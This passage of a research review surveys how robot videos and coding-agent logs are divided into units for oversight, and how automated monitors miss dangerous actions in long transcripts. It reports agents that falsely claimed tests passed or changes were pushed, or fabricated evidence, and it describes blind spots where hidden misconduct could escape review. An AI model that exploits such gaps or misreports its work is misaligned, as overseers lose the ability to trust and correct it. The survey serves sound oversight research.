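A vision-language model finds event boundaries better when it starts from another method's proposals. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the boundaries in Kinetics-GEBD clips directly. They then tried a simple label-free method that looks for moments where the frames before are alike, the frames after are alike, and the two groups differ. Finally, they gave Gemini that method's proposals to refine.

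| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Label-free method alone | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Proposals refined by Gemini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

When Gemini marked a boundary by itself, it was usually right, but it missed nearly half of the boundaries. Kang and colleagues then applied a similar process to 266 hours of video from cameras that people wore, with Gemini accepting or rejecting each proposed boundary. This produced 5,282 boundaries, about one every three minutes. In a check of 100 proposals, Gemini agreed with the majority of ten people about as closely as individual people did. The check couldn't reveal boundaries that the first stage never proposed.

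A robot's own signals can supply candidate boundaries. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) uses movement and gripper data to estimate when each subtask ended, then has a model look for the earliest frame in which the subtask is visibly complete. Wei and colleagues' PhysExtend places boundaries from such signals alone, using an annotated recording of the same task as a guide. With one annotated recording, it scored 71.0 on the F1 measure that requires correct labels, while GPT-5.6-sol scored 35.0 on the same set of tasks.

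The comparison is uneven because PhysExtend starts with a list of the actions that occur and their order. Wei and colleagues exclude tasks in which that order varies, such as sweeping tasks where only some runs end with emptying the trash. *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise has a model divide the first demonstration of a task and then fit the same list of skills to the others. This keeps labels consistent across normal runs, but it can hide departures from the usual sequence, as LOKI's labels can.

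### What the camera doesn't record

Video can show that a gripper touched a glass, which glass it was and whether the glass fell over. It rarely shows how hard the gripper pressed, so a safe grip and a dangerous one may look the same until something breaks. Force readings can distinguish the two grips but don't identify the object. *Learning Multi-Task Robot Trajectory Segmentation from Visual and Kinematic Streams* therefore combines images with movement data to separate phases such as grasping, inserting and nudging.

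Neither source directly shows why the robot acted, so the overseer also needs the user's instruction. The camera also does not record actions in software. For example, a robot could raise its own speed limit or send its camera footage to someone while its arm stays still, and a segmentation based only on video would show an idle period.

The robot's own arm and other objects can also block the view. *From Foundation to Application* gives the model both overhead and wrist views to make it easier to interpret contact between the gripper and an object. If every view is blocked, a model may guess based on what usually happens next. *RoboChrono* (2026) tested for such guessing by removing the images from questions about robot recordings. The accuracy of five models fell by 22.1 percentage points when they had to name the current action, but by only 0.7 points when they had to predict the next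 one. Their predictions of the next action therefore depended very little on the images.

Prompts can make this worse. For example, *EventVLA* prompts the model to favor consistency with the task instruction when the images are ambiguous. That is sensible for labeling successful demonstrations, but an overseer needs the opposite, because an ambiguous moment may be where the robot departed from its instructions.

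### What the labels and smoothing hide

When labels come from a fixed list, unanticipated behavior may be labeled "background" instead of getting the nearest action's label. Background is a catch-all for frames that belong to no listed action, and it can make up most of a recording. *Learning to Segment Actions from Observation and Narration* (Fried, Alayrac and colleagues, 2020) uses instructional videos in which 72% of frames are background. Labeling every frame "background" would therefore be 72% accurate, so the paper also reports accuracy on the remaining frames alone. If a household robot stopped to film documents on a desk, the footage could easily be labeled background, so an overseer shouldn't skip background segments.

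The training videos create a related problem. According to Ding, Sener and Yao, most recorded datasets for action segmentation show cooking and other kitchen work. The people in them mostly know what they are doing, so the videos contain few spills, collisions or improvised repairs. Coverage of ordinary actions can also be very uneven. In one breakfast dataset, frying a pancake fills 639 times as many frames as taking butter. Such data gives a network little footage of brief actions to learn from, and possibly none of harmful ones.

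Brief contact is especially easy to miss. If a robot arm strikes a person's hand for a quarter of a second, there is about a 50% chance that no frame shows it when the video is sampled at two frames per second. Sparser sampling misses more. *RoboGaze* (2026), which evaluates computer-generated robot videos, found that with 16 evenly spaced frames, 68% of the events in clips longer than 40 seconds fell entirely between two frames.

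Even when a frame captures the contact, later processing may remove it. At 15 frames per second, the blow fills about four frames. The relabeling rule that improved scores on 50Salads would assign those frames to the previous action, and ASRF's vote would do the same unless its other branch detected boundaries around them. *WGO Bench*, a benchmark of robot and first-person videos from Macrodata Labs, asks annotators to mark completed events and not every small adjustment, so its reference segments may not record such contact. A developer can preserve it by storing collision alarms and force peaks as separate markers on the video and preventing smoothing steps from deleting them.

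## How can the log of a tool-using language-model agent be divided?

Unlike a robot recording, a tool log is already divided into entries, because software writes one whenever the user sends a message, the model responds, or a tool starts or finishes. Using these boundaries requires no judgment, but most of them produce units much too small or much too large for review. To get units of a useful size, developers can cut the log at fixed lengths, group actions by type, use a language model to mark where the work changes, or have the agent state what it is about to do.

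### Boundaries the software records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which it defines as a unit of work with a name, a start time, an end time and the ID of its parent, the span that gave rise to it. The spans of one run make up a trace, which OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes as a graph whose parent links never form a loop.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for what agents do, including `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool`, and `chat` for a call to the model. An agent that fixes a login bug and delegates one question might leave this trace:

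- `invoke_agent`: fix the login bug
  - `chat`
  - `execute_tool`: read a file
  - `chat`
  - `invoke_agent`: find out when sessions expire
    - `chat`
    - `execute_tool`: search the documentation
  - `chat`
  - `execute_tool`: run the tests

A conversation ID links the spans of one session. The conventions still have the status "Development", so two tools may record the same run differently.

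Spans record the order of operations and which operation led to which. *A^2E* (2026), which presents an auditing engine built on spans, adds that their durations help find delays and their status helps locate failures. The sub-agent also gets its own branch, which an overseer can review separately. But everything the main agent does itself is on one level. In the research run described earlier, the main agent's 554 tool calls could form one long list, with nothing to show where it stopped reading and started experimenting. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) concludes that agents have no defined unit of observation, because a single model call is too small and a full trajectory takes a lot of work to examine.

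A span's status can also be misleading. If a tool returns an out-of-date record without an error, the span looks normal. *Towards an Agent Operating System* gives the example of an agent that retrieves a stale memory at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. The spans don't record how up to date the memory was.

New user messages are more useful boundaries, but many sessions contain only one user message. Overseers who want other units have to add them. According to *Annotrace* (2026), platforms such as LangSmith and Langfuse display traces but lack support for structured human annotation. The paper's tool converts six trace formats into nested steps that people can label one by one. A language model suggests questions for annotators and drafts answers. The tool makes it easier to record judgments about individual steps, but someone still has to decide which steps belong together.

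### Windows of fixed length

The simplest way to get larger units is to cut the log into blocks of a fixed number of entries. An overseer can choose a block length that fits the reviewer's capacity, whereas methods that cut by meaning may produce units that exceed it. However, a cut may separate an action from its result.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* avoids most such cuts with a method called STITCH. It treats a point in the log as safe if a tool has just returned its result or the user has just given a new instruction. A point is unsafe while a tool call is still waiting for its result. Each window also has a minimum length, L_min, and a maximum length, L_max. If the previous window ended after entry bₖ₋₁, the next one ends at

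bₖ = the first safe point at least L_min entries after bₖ₋₁, or bₖ₋₁ + L_max if no safe point comes sooner

Suppose L_min is 5 and L_max is 8. Entry 1 is the user's instruction, and calls and results alternate after that, so every result has an odd number. The first window ends after entry 5, which is a result. The second could end after entry 10 at the earliest, but that entry is a call, so STITCH cuts after its result, entry 11. If the agent then sends nine calls at once, the third window reaches the maximum without a safe point, and STITCH cuts after entry 19, before any of those calls has a result.

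The rule keeps each action with its result, but it does not depend on what the agent is doing. If a log already stores each call and its result as one step, every gap between steps is a safe place to cut, and STITCH produces ordinary windows of the minimum length.

A language model reads each window along with a summary of what came before and divides it into subtasks, which are the units it scores. A final pass judges the whole run from the scored subtasks. A subtask that crosses a window's edge is still split in two, although the summary can help the model recognize the second piece as a continuation. STITCH was built to select training data and was tested by how well the trained models wrote code, which is only indirect evidence about its boundaries.

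### What the type of action leaves out

Tool names and action types are already in the log, so grouping by them takes almost no work. But in one case that Zheng and colleagues studied with their tool AgentPProf, this grouping hid the main problem. Agents had failed three times to set up a Git server (a server for storing and sharing code) that users could reach with a password. Of the 489 operations in these runs, 105 were attempts to sort out authentication. 102 of those were labelled only "run", as were 97 unrelated operations. Grouping by broader kinds of action split the 105 across six groups, including execution, version control and editing.

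The authentication work took up 21% of the operations but 46% of the tokens. In all three runs, the agents kept trying variations on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, instead of fixing the credentials. An overseer who looked only at action types would have seen many commands without seeing that they had a common cause.

Labels work better if they take earlier steps into account. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to label each step of a coding agent as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). For example, opening a file counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file, and as exploration otherwise. Searching for text counts as exploration even after an edit. Seven annotators labeled 200 steps to test whether the categories were clear, and their labels matched 96% of the time.

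An overseer could place a boundary wherever the category changes, but an agent that repeatedly edits a file and runs a test would then start a new segment at almost every step. The categories also don't capture purpose, because a requested bug fix and an unrequested change to the access rules both count as implementation.

Steps can also be sorted by whether they change anything. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) build a tree in which steps that only inspect the code or environment stay under the current state, and each step that modifies something starts a new state below it. They use the tree to help a language model locate faults. The tree could also help an overseer see what an agent had looked at before making a change.

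### Cutting where the responsibility changes

AgentPProf divides a log by what Zheng and colleagues call responsibility, meaning the piece of work the agent is doing at the time. They assume that a task takes up one unbroken stretch of the log and consists of smaller unbroken stretches. Their method, recursive operation segmentation, works as follows:

1. Treat the whole run as one interval.
2. Find the points inside it where the agent's responsibility changes.
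3. Cut at those points, and give each new interval a short name that starts with a verb.
4. Repeat the search inside each new interval.
5. Stop dividing an interval once it reads as one coherent piece of work.

A person, a statistical rule or a language model could make these decisions. In the main tests, the segmenter was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6-sol. For each step it received the prompt, the command and a summary of the output. It didn't have to label every step, only to write a mark wherever the responsibility changed, and it could reread the run and revise its marks until it was satisfied. Its instructions illustrate the format with a Git deployment:

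| Mark at step | Path | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deploy git server | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | deploy git server > diagnose SSH access | 4 to 14 |
| 15 | deploy git server > verify web endpoint | 15 onward |

Steps without a mark inherit the path above them, so three marks divide the whole run. Step 9, for example, belongs to both "diagnose SSH access" and the larger interval "deploy git server". The software checks that the intervals nest and together cover every step.

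The names let an overseer compare runs. In the three failed deployments, the segmenter used the name "diagnose authentication" each time, so AgentPProf could add up the cost of that work even though the commands differed. Free-form names vary too much to be compared reliably across a larger collection, so Zheng and colleagues reduced 3,895 different names from 405 runs to 783 standard ones.

Segmenting a run took an average of about 30,000 input tokens and 573 output tokens. Giving the segmenter an outline and selected results instead of every step's full content saved about 20% of the tokens with little loss of quality. But these runs averaged only about 52 operations. The log of a much longer run might be too long for the segmenter to read at once, in which case it would have to read the log in windows.

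### How closely the segments match human stages

The 405 runs come from CodeTraceBench, a collection that Li and colleagues built for studying how coding agents fail. The researchers annotated the runs themselves and assigned every step to one of five stages:

- checking the environment
- installing dependencies
- inspecting and debugging
- patching
- verifying

Each unbroken block of work in one stage counts as a separate segment, so an agent that returns to an earlier stage starts a new segment. Each annotator handled all the runs of a given task and had the reference solution for that task.

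These stages are kinds of activity, whereas the segmenter split the log at changes of responsibility. Diagnosing an authentication problem can involve inspecting, patching and verifying, so the human annotation may have three segments where the segmenter reasonably produces one.

It is also unclear how high a method could score. A second annotator labeled 15% of the runs, and Li and colleagues report a Cohen's κ of 0.73 for identifying the step that set off the failure, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That figure doesn't measure how well people agree on stage boundaries.

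| Method | B³ precision | B³ recall | B³ F1 | Exact boundary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, recursive segmentation | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Statistical method using recurring patterns | 0.782 | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model, one turn at a time | 0.557 | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.257 |
| Raw action types | 0.891 | 0.388 | 0.541 | not given |
| Recorded tree of calls | 0.975 | 0.249 | 0.397 | 0.259 |
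| Every recorded step separate | 0.983 | 0.221 | 0.361 | 0.246 |

The recorded tree almost never mixes two stages in one group, but its groups are tiny. On average, a step's group contains only a quarter of the human segment that the step belongs to. The small language model often merges different stages. Codex best balances keeping different stages separate with keeping each stage whole.

Codex is much less good at placing boundaries exactly, but its score of 0.480 is still far ahead of the others, which do little better than putting a boundary after every step. Some of its misplaced boundaries may be off by only one step, which would hardly matter to an overseer. The comparison also leaves out two useful baselines, cutting each run into equal pieces and not cutting it at all.

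Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to over-segmentation, and Codex did place 4,496 marks where the annotators had 2,948 stages. Extra cuts do limited harm if an overseer can move up a level and read the larger interval. But they can't explain the B³ precision of 0.793, which means that about a fifth of the average step's group belongs to another stage. The boundary score is consistent with this. If it pools all the runs and counts every mark after a run's first as a boundary, Codex found about 63% of the human boundaries exactly, and about 39% of its boundaries matched a human one.

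With the same instruction, Codex's B³ F1 fell to 0.448 on OSWorld-Human, a set of 287 computer-use sessions, because Codex divided the sessions into whole tasks while the reference had smaller units. A statistical method without a language model scored 0.786, and a simple classifier trained on labeled examples scored 0.816.

The same stopping rule therefore gave segments that were too fine for one reference and too coarse for the other. "One coherent piece of work" doesn't specify a size. An overseer who needs segments of a particular size would have to describe that size in the instruction, preferably with examples from similar logs, and check the result.

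### Subgoals the agent states in advance

A developer can have the agent state its subgoals as it works, instead of inferring them from the finished log. *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prompts the agent to name a subgoal before it acts. Once the agent decides it has achieved the subgoal, a summary replaces the detailed actions and results in its working memory, and the agent names the next subgoal. It can retrieve the details if it needs them.

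This method raised GPT-4's success rate on five planning tasks and text games from 21% to 42%. The gain came partly from the shorter memory, since agents that stated subgoals but kept all the details did less well. The experiment shows that subgoals can help an agent manage its memory, but it does not show that they help an overseer. GPT-4 also wrote the summaries of its own work, so an overseer would need a separate copy of the original steps.

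*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026) tested whether the boundaries an agent declares match real changes in its work. Coding agents had to declare each new hypothesis about the cause of a problem, and a segment lasted until the next declaration. The declarations averaged 52 tokens and added about 10% to what the agents wrote. The median segment contained 9.5 tool calls, and one in ten contained 37 or more.

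Wei then deleted the declarations and asked another model to match each segment's actions to one of the hypotheses from the same run. The model was right 49.5% of the time with the declared segments and 43.1% of the time with segments of equal length, compared with 20.8% by chance. The declared boundaries follow the work more closely, but equal segments kept more than three-quarters of the advantage over chance. The test also favored the declared segments by skipping very short ones.

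These boundaries are hard to recover without the declarations. Wei tried to mark them in 13 runs with the hypotheses hidden, using only the commands, their outputs and machine-written descriptions of the commands. Wei's 62 marks came within one step of 24 of the 40 declared boundaries, while random marks would have matched 11.5 on average. Wei knew what kind of boundary to look for, so another reader might do worse. Cutting after every test run did no better than chance, whether the rule defined a test strictly or loosely.

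A subgoal that the agent states in advance is available while the run continues, and it records what the agent gave as its aim before the outcome was known. In Wei's system, a reviewing model can also reject a particular hypothesis, and the agent then has to look for another. But stated subgoals require a developer to set up the agent before the run starts. A segmenter that infers subgoals, such as AgentPProf's, can divide existing logs, including those of agents that stated no plan or a misleading one.

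A subgoal label may not show that an agent has misunderstood its situation, even when the agent sincerely pursues that subgoal. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* studies pairs of models playing grid-based games, where a planner sets subgoals and an actor carries them out. Both models reported what they believed about the same scene. In one puzzle, the actor thought a box was one column farther to the right than it was, and pushed the box into an unrecoverable position. Among runs in which the actor always pursued its assigned subgoal, 82.9% contained at least one disagreement between the two models about the scene. An overseer who checked only whether the actor followed its subgoals would miss these disagreements.

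### Plans and closing summaries

Many agents write a plan at the start of a run and a report at the end, and either might serve as an outline of the run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these plans and reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat.

The median session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the average report referred to only 9.4% of the session's actions. That alone doesn't show that the reports were poor, since any short report has to leave out most actions. However, when a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report, its average F1 was only 0.20. Reports can help an overseer decide where to look, but they contain too little information to serve as the unit of review.

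An agent's plan is an unreliable outline of its run. In sessions with a recognizable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Some agents also keep a structured task list while describing their next steps in prose, and the two matched poorly, with an average F1 of 0.275. The task list usually follows the user's request, while the prose covers the next few steps in the code, so dividing a run by one would give quite different segments from dividing it by the other.

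Departing from a plan is not in itself a sign of bad work. Developers were no more likely to later change or remove an agent's code when the agent had strayed further from its plan. An overseer who flagged every departure would mostly find ordinary adjustments.

The researchers also asked whether reports describe the plan instead of what happened. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, such as read, write and execute. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then calculated

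divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / length of P

repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / length of R

Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, but the log contains read, write, read, write. The report lists a write and an execution. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report matches the plan on both actions but the log on only one, so repair is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A positive repair value means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

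Repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift toward the plan when the agent departs from it. The correlation is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because part of it follows from how repair and divergence are calculated. If the log contains every planned action in order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so repair can't be positive when divergence is zero.

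Individual cases are more worrying for an overseer. In one report, an agent claimed that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, an agent claimed that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contains no such command. The agents may have believed these claims, so the cases are evidence of inaccurate reporting but not of intent to deceive.

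### Where the outline can mislead

A model that reads a finished run before naming its parts knows how the run ended, which can make earlier actions look more purposeful than they were. Suppose an agent opens a file of passwords for no clear reason and later uses one of them to fix a login problem. The model may put both steps under "diagnose authentication", and the overseer may never ask why the agent opened the file. A developer could test for this by having the model name each part using only the steps up to that point, then comparing those names with the ones it gives after reading the whole run. The small model in the table above worked one turn at a time and scored lower than Codex, but it was also far less capable, so the difference doesn't show how much hindsight contributed.

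A name also may not show everything that happened in a single step. One "run" command may start a script that changes hundreds of files. AgentPProf can attach recordings from the operating system, and in one test it placed all 1,520 recorded process starts and file operations under the tasks that caused them. An overseer can then check which files the agent read or changed during a segment without relying on the segment's name.

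The segmenter may rely too much on the agent's account of its work. If the agent falsely claims that all tests passed, the segmenter may create a segment called "verify fix" even though the agent ran no tests. The agent's explanations are still useful, because it isn't always clear from the commands alone why the agent ran them. One precaution is to segment the log once with the explanations and once without, and look closely at where the segment names or boundaries differ.

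Parallel work doesn't fit the assumption that each task takes up one unbroken stretch of the log. If an agent repairs a test while a sub-agent updates the documentation, their steps may alternate, and the segmenter must either cut at nearly every step or put both tasks in one segment. Li and colleagues had problems with the order of steps when they analyzed Claude Code, which can run several tools at once. The span tree handles parallel work better because it records each span's start time, end time and parent. AgentPProf places a sub-agent's operations under the task that the main agent was doing at the time, so they remain visible. But if the sub-agent does something outside its assignment, that work also appears under the assigned task's name.

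Finally, a language-model segmenter may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread an instruction in the same way, the segmenter will give the resulting work a reasonable name and mark no change of responsibility. The risk is probably greater when the two come from the same model family. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a Claude model to check claims in sessions that came mostly from Claude Code. On 99 claims that simple rules couldn't settle, the model found support in the log for 67%, while a person found it for 36%. The researchers didn't test a model from another family, so it's unclear whether the leniency came from the shared origin or would affect any language model.

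## Do automated reviewers find more when they read in units?

Some language models can now read close to a million tokens at once, so a monitor could review most agent runs whole. The same reviewer would then see both causes and their distant effects, and nobody would have to decide where to divide the run. The argument for units is that reviewers overlook things in long texts. The evidence supports this, but most of it concerns task failure, and few experiments separate the effect of dividing a run from the effects of better prompts and extra model calls.

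### Long transcripts hide dangerous actions

The most direct evidence on misconduct comes from *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026), which tested whether language models could flag subtly dangerous actions in a coding agent's transcripts. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed these actions 2 to 30 times more often when the transcripts followed 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work than when they were shown alone. A monitor that misses 2% of such actions in short transcripts would miss 60% if its miss rate rose thirtyfold. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be tested on long transcripts to find out.

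The models seem to have trouble noticing the dangerous action rather than understanding it. They could identify an obvious one when the transcript ended right after it, but often missed it when harmless text surrounded it. They did worst when it was near the middle of the transcript. Reminding the models after every tool call to look for harmful actions helped them catch obvious ones but not subtle ones.

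Martin and Roger also tried reviewing a run repeatedly as it grows. The monitor reads everything up to one action, later reads everything up to another, and so on, so that more of the actions come near the end of some text. More frequent reviews caught more dangerous actions, but the monitor has to reread the early steps each time. If a run has N tokens and the monitor reviews it at m evenly spaced points, it reads a total of

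N/m + 2N/m + … + N = N(m + 1)/2

tokens. Ten reviews therefore require 5.5 times as much reading as one. The main log of the research agent described earlier held about 1.4 million tokens and 554 tool calls, so a review after every call would add up to almost 390 million tokens. A developer can reduce the cost by reviewing a random sample of these points, or by reusing the model's stored computations for text it has already processed.

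Repeated review also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each review of a harmless run has a 2% chance of raising one, ten independent reviews have an 18% chance of raising at least one. The true figure would probably be lower because the reviews cover overlapping text. Reviewing a run in ten separate segments carries a similar risk, although the monitor then reads each step only once.

Length can also distort a monitor's suspicion scores. *Paranoid Monitors* found that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones, and that extracting the facts before judging them corrected this. Neither paper's main remedy was to cut a run into separate segments. Their results support giving reviewers less to read at a time, but they don't show where to divide a run.

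### Segment, diagnose, summarize

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, tested separate segments directly. Their agents operate websites and apps by clicking and typing, and the reviewer has to decide whether the agent completed its task, not whether it misbehaved. GUIDE has three stages:

1. **Segmentation.** A language model reads the task and a text summary of the actions. It returns a set of boundaries and a short description of the subgoal of each segment.
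2. **Diagnosis.** A separate call reviews each segment. The model receives the segment's actions and screenshots, a screenshot of the final state and the descriptions of all the segments. It lists any faulty steps with their causes and possible fixes, then rates the segment as a success, a partial success or a failure.
3. **Summary.** A last call reads the task and all the diagnoses, and decides whether the run as a whole succeeded.

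The main test used 932 runs from an e-commerce platform, where agents managed orders, searched for products and listed them for sale. The runs had 5 to 80 steps and averaged about 19. People had labeled 345 of them as successes and 587 as failures. GUIDE divided the runs into about 3,300 segments, or three to four per run.

GUIDE's verdict was correct for 95.8% of the runs, compared with 90.5% for the best alternative, WebJudge, which picks out key screenshots and judges the whole run from them at once. The reported precision and recall imply that GUIDE accepted 17 of the 587 failed runs as successes, while WebJudge accepted 60.

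The next table shows accuracy by number of steps in a run. Autonomous Evaluation judges a run from its actions and last screenshot. The plan-first method works out the expected subtasks from the instruction, then tries to match them to what the agent did.

| Method | Under 10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 97.6 | 94.9 | 93.8 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
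| WebJudge | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 75.0 |
| Autonomous Evaluation | 87.9 | 85.0 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 81.8 |
| Plan-first | 94.1 | 92.1 | 88.3 | 67.1 | 40.0 | 27.3 |

The last column needs care because only 18.2% of the longest runs succeeded. A reviewer that always answered "failure" would be right 81.8% of the time, which equals Autonomous Evaluation's score and beats WebJudge's. Judging from the percentages, this group probably has only 44 runs, with 3 mistakes by GUIDE and 11 by WebJudge. The trend across the other columns is more convincing, with GUIDE's lead over WebJudge growing from 2.4 points at 10 to 20 steps to 10.6 points at 40 to 50.

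The plan-first method's low score suggests that segments should not come from a plan fixed in advance. The method scored 27.3% on runs that mostly failed, so it must have accepted at least two-thirds of the failures as successes. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to its rigid plan, since real runs often take unexpected turns. GUIDE also divides each run by subtask, but it takes the subtasks from the agent's actions.

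GUIDE's advantage was smaller on two public collections. On 1,302 web-agent runs, 86.7% of the runs GUIDE accepted were real successes, compared with 82.0% for WebJudge using the same model. On 480 phone recordings, GUIDE's accuracy was 94.9% and WebJudge's was 92.6%. On the phone recordings that show people instead of agents, GUIDE did slightly worse than a method that saw only the actions and the last screenshot (85.6% compared with 86.1%).

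### How much of GUIDE's gain comes from the segments?

Zhai and colleagues also tested versions of GUIDE with a part removed. The error counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Version | Accuracy | Failures accepted (of 587) | Successes rejected (of 345) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.8% | 17 | 22 |
| Segments with verdicts but no error analysis | 93.2% | 43 | 20 |
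| Segments, all of which must succeed | 87.4% | 11 | 106 |
| One plain question about the whole run | 85.6% | 79 | 55 |
| Diagnostic prompt applied to the whole run | 74.1% | 176 | 65 |

Removing segmentation lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 74.1%, but this drop overstates how much segmentation helps. The version without segments applied the diagnostic prompt, which was written for short pieces, to whole runs. It did worse than asking one plain question about the same runs, and much of the loss therefore came from using a prompt unsuited to whole runs.

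A fairer comparison is between the plain question, at 85.6%, and segmentation without error analysis, at 93.2%. Segmentation then adds 7.6 points, and error analysis adds another 2.6.

Even this comparison changes more than the amount of text in each call. A run with four segments takes six model calls instead of one, and the last call can compare the earlier answers. Asking the plain question six times and taking the majority answer would show how much the extra calls contribute. Cutting each run into equal pieces would show whether it matters where the boundaries fall. Zhai and colleagues report neither test.

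Recall also depends heavily on how the reviewer combines the verdicts. It fell from 93.6% to 69.3% under a rule that rejected a run unless every segment fully succeeded, because agents often fail at something and then recover. The summary stage can take the recovery into account.

That flexibility makes sense for judging whether a task succeeded but could be dangerous when looking for misconduct. Suppose an agent sends a customer list to a stranger in its second segment and completes the order correctly in its fifth. Completing the order doesn't undo the leak, so a reviewer looking for misconduct should report the second segment however the run ends. The strict rule is closer to what this reviewer needs, and it also accepted the fewest failures.

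The evidence that GUIDE's segments are good is weaker than it looks. A model judged whether each segment was coherent and matched its description, and rated 99.4% as usable. One person then labeled 200 segments and agreed closely with the model (Cohen's κ of 0.89). But if only 0.6% of segments are poor, a random sample of 200 would contain about one. A κ of 0.89 requires at least four that both the person and the model rejected, so the sample probably contained more poor segments than expected. It still contained too few to test well whether the model catches them.

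The check was also lenient, because the model and the person only had to approve existing segments. It didn't test whether a fault and the evidence for it fell in the same segment.

Better boundaries might not remove many of GUIDE's remaining errors. It misjudged 39 runs, mostly because it lacked information about the platform's conventions, such as what counts as a completed order. Zhai and colleagues suggest adding these conventions to the prompt.

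### Finding the faulty steps

CodeTracer's task is harder than GUIDE's because it must identify which steps of a coding run were faulty. Li and colleagues first convert the logs of different agents into a standard format, then build the tree described earlier, in which only a step that changes something starts a new level.

Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again. Each edit starts a new level, so the test run and the error message are on the same level as the first edit. A reviewer can see at once that the agent ran the tests after its first edit but not after its second.

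The diagnosing model starts from the tree, which has a short summary of each step, and opens the full record only for steps that look suspicious. It must open a step's record before labeling it. A step counts as faulty if it made a wrong change or if it was an inspection that added nothing useful. The table gives the F1 score for finding the steps that people had marked as faulty.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
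|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 16.2 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Simple diagnosis loop | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Loop with standardized logs | 28.1 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Full method, with the tree | 46.6 | 48.0 | 46.1 |

The full method also used a little over half as many tokens as direct prompting. With GPT-5, the average fell from 58,500 tokens per run to 31,100.

The tree adds 16 to 17 points to F1 when every row's F1 is calculated from average precision and average recall. The reported scores show a gain of about 18 points, but the rows don't seem to use the same formula. The first and last rows match this calculation. The middle rows are lower than it would give, as they would be if Li and colleagues had calculated F1 for each run and then averaged the results.

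Other information may also account for some of the tree's gain. The full method's prompt lists the run's stages, with the first and last step of each, and the direct prompt doesn't. If these stages came from the human annotations, CodeTracer had help that a reviewer of a new log would lack. The step summaries could be useful even in a flat list. Giving the model the same summaries and stages without the tree's levels would show how much the levels matter.

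CodeTracer's results on run length are inconsistent. In one analysis, the full method's lead over the simple loop grows from 1.2 points on runs of up to 15 steps to 5.1 points on runs of more than 40. Those figures can't be reconciled with an overall lead of about 27 points. When Li and colleagues group runs by difficulty instead, the lead shrinks from about 29 or 30 points on easy runs to 24–26 on hard ones. The paper therefore doesn't provide clear evidence that structure helps more as runs get longer.

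With the tree, 40% to 45% of the steps the models flagged were ones people had marked, and the models found 50% to 55% of the marked steps. An overseer would therefore still have to check the models' output by hand.

The scores also don't measure whether CodeTracer can find dishonesty. Li and colleagues noticed that on tasks none of the models could solve, agents often fabricated evidence or presented placeholder output as real results. But the annotators' list of error types has no category for fabrication, only for mistakes such as wrong hypotheses and misread tests.

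### When reading everything works better

Zheng and colleagues found a case in which reading whole records worked better than reading them in units. They asked Grok 4.5 to rank the steps in each of 220 records of failed runs by how likely they were to be faulty. If a record has one faulty step, the score is 1 divided by that step's rank, so ranking it second earns 0.5. Records with several faulty steps are scored with a generalization of this formula.

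| What the model read | Average score | Share of the text opened |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 0.502 | 100% |
| Up to five groups, chosen by AgentPProf's names | 0.455 | 53% |
| Groups chosen by raw action names | 0.465 | 65% |

AgentPProf's descriptive names reduced the amount of reading compared with raw action names but didn't improve the ranking, which was best when the reviewer read everything.

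This is consistent with GUIDE, because the two methods use segments differently. GUIDE reviews every segment, while the guided reader opens only those whose names look relevant and can't examine a fault in a segment it leaves closed. The records were also short. Reading one in full took about 12,600 tokens, compared with the 800,000 tokens of added text in Martin and Roger's test. Skipping half of such a short record saves few tokens and risks missing the fault.

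Segments can also supplement a reading of the whole run. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues took judges that assess the steps of a run but leave many of them tied, and used scores for AgentPProf's groups to break the ties. This raised the average ranking score by 0.031 to 0.117 on three benchmarks. Any reasonable tiebreaker might have produced part of this improvement.

A simpler signal can detect some faults as well as segments can. AgentPProf's segments helped identify web-agent runs that experts had labeled as looping, with an average precision of 0.634, compared with 0.398 by chance. A fixed rule based on repeated actions and errors scored 0.656. Unlike the rule, the segments also showed what the agents were retrying.

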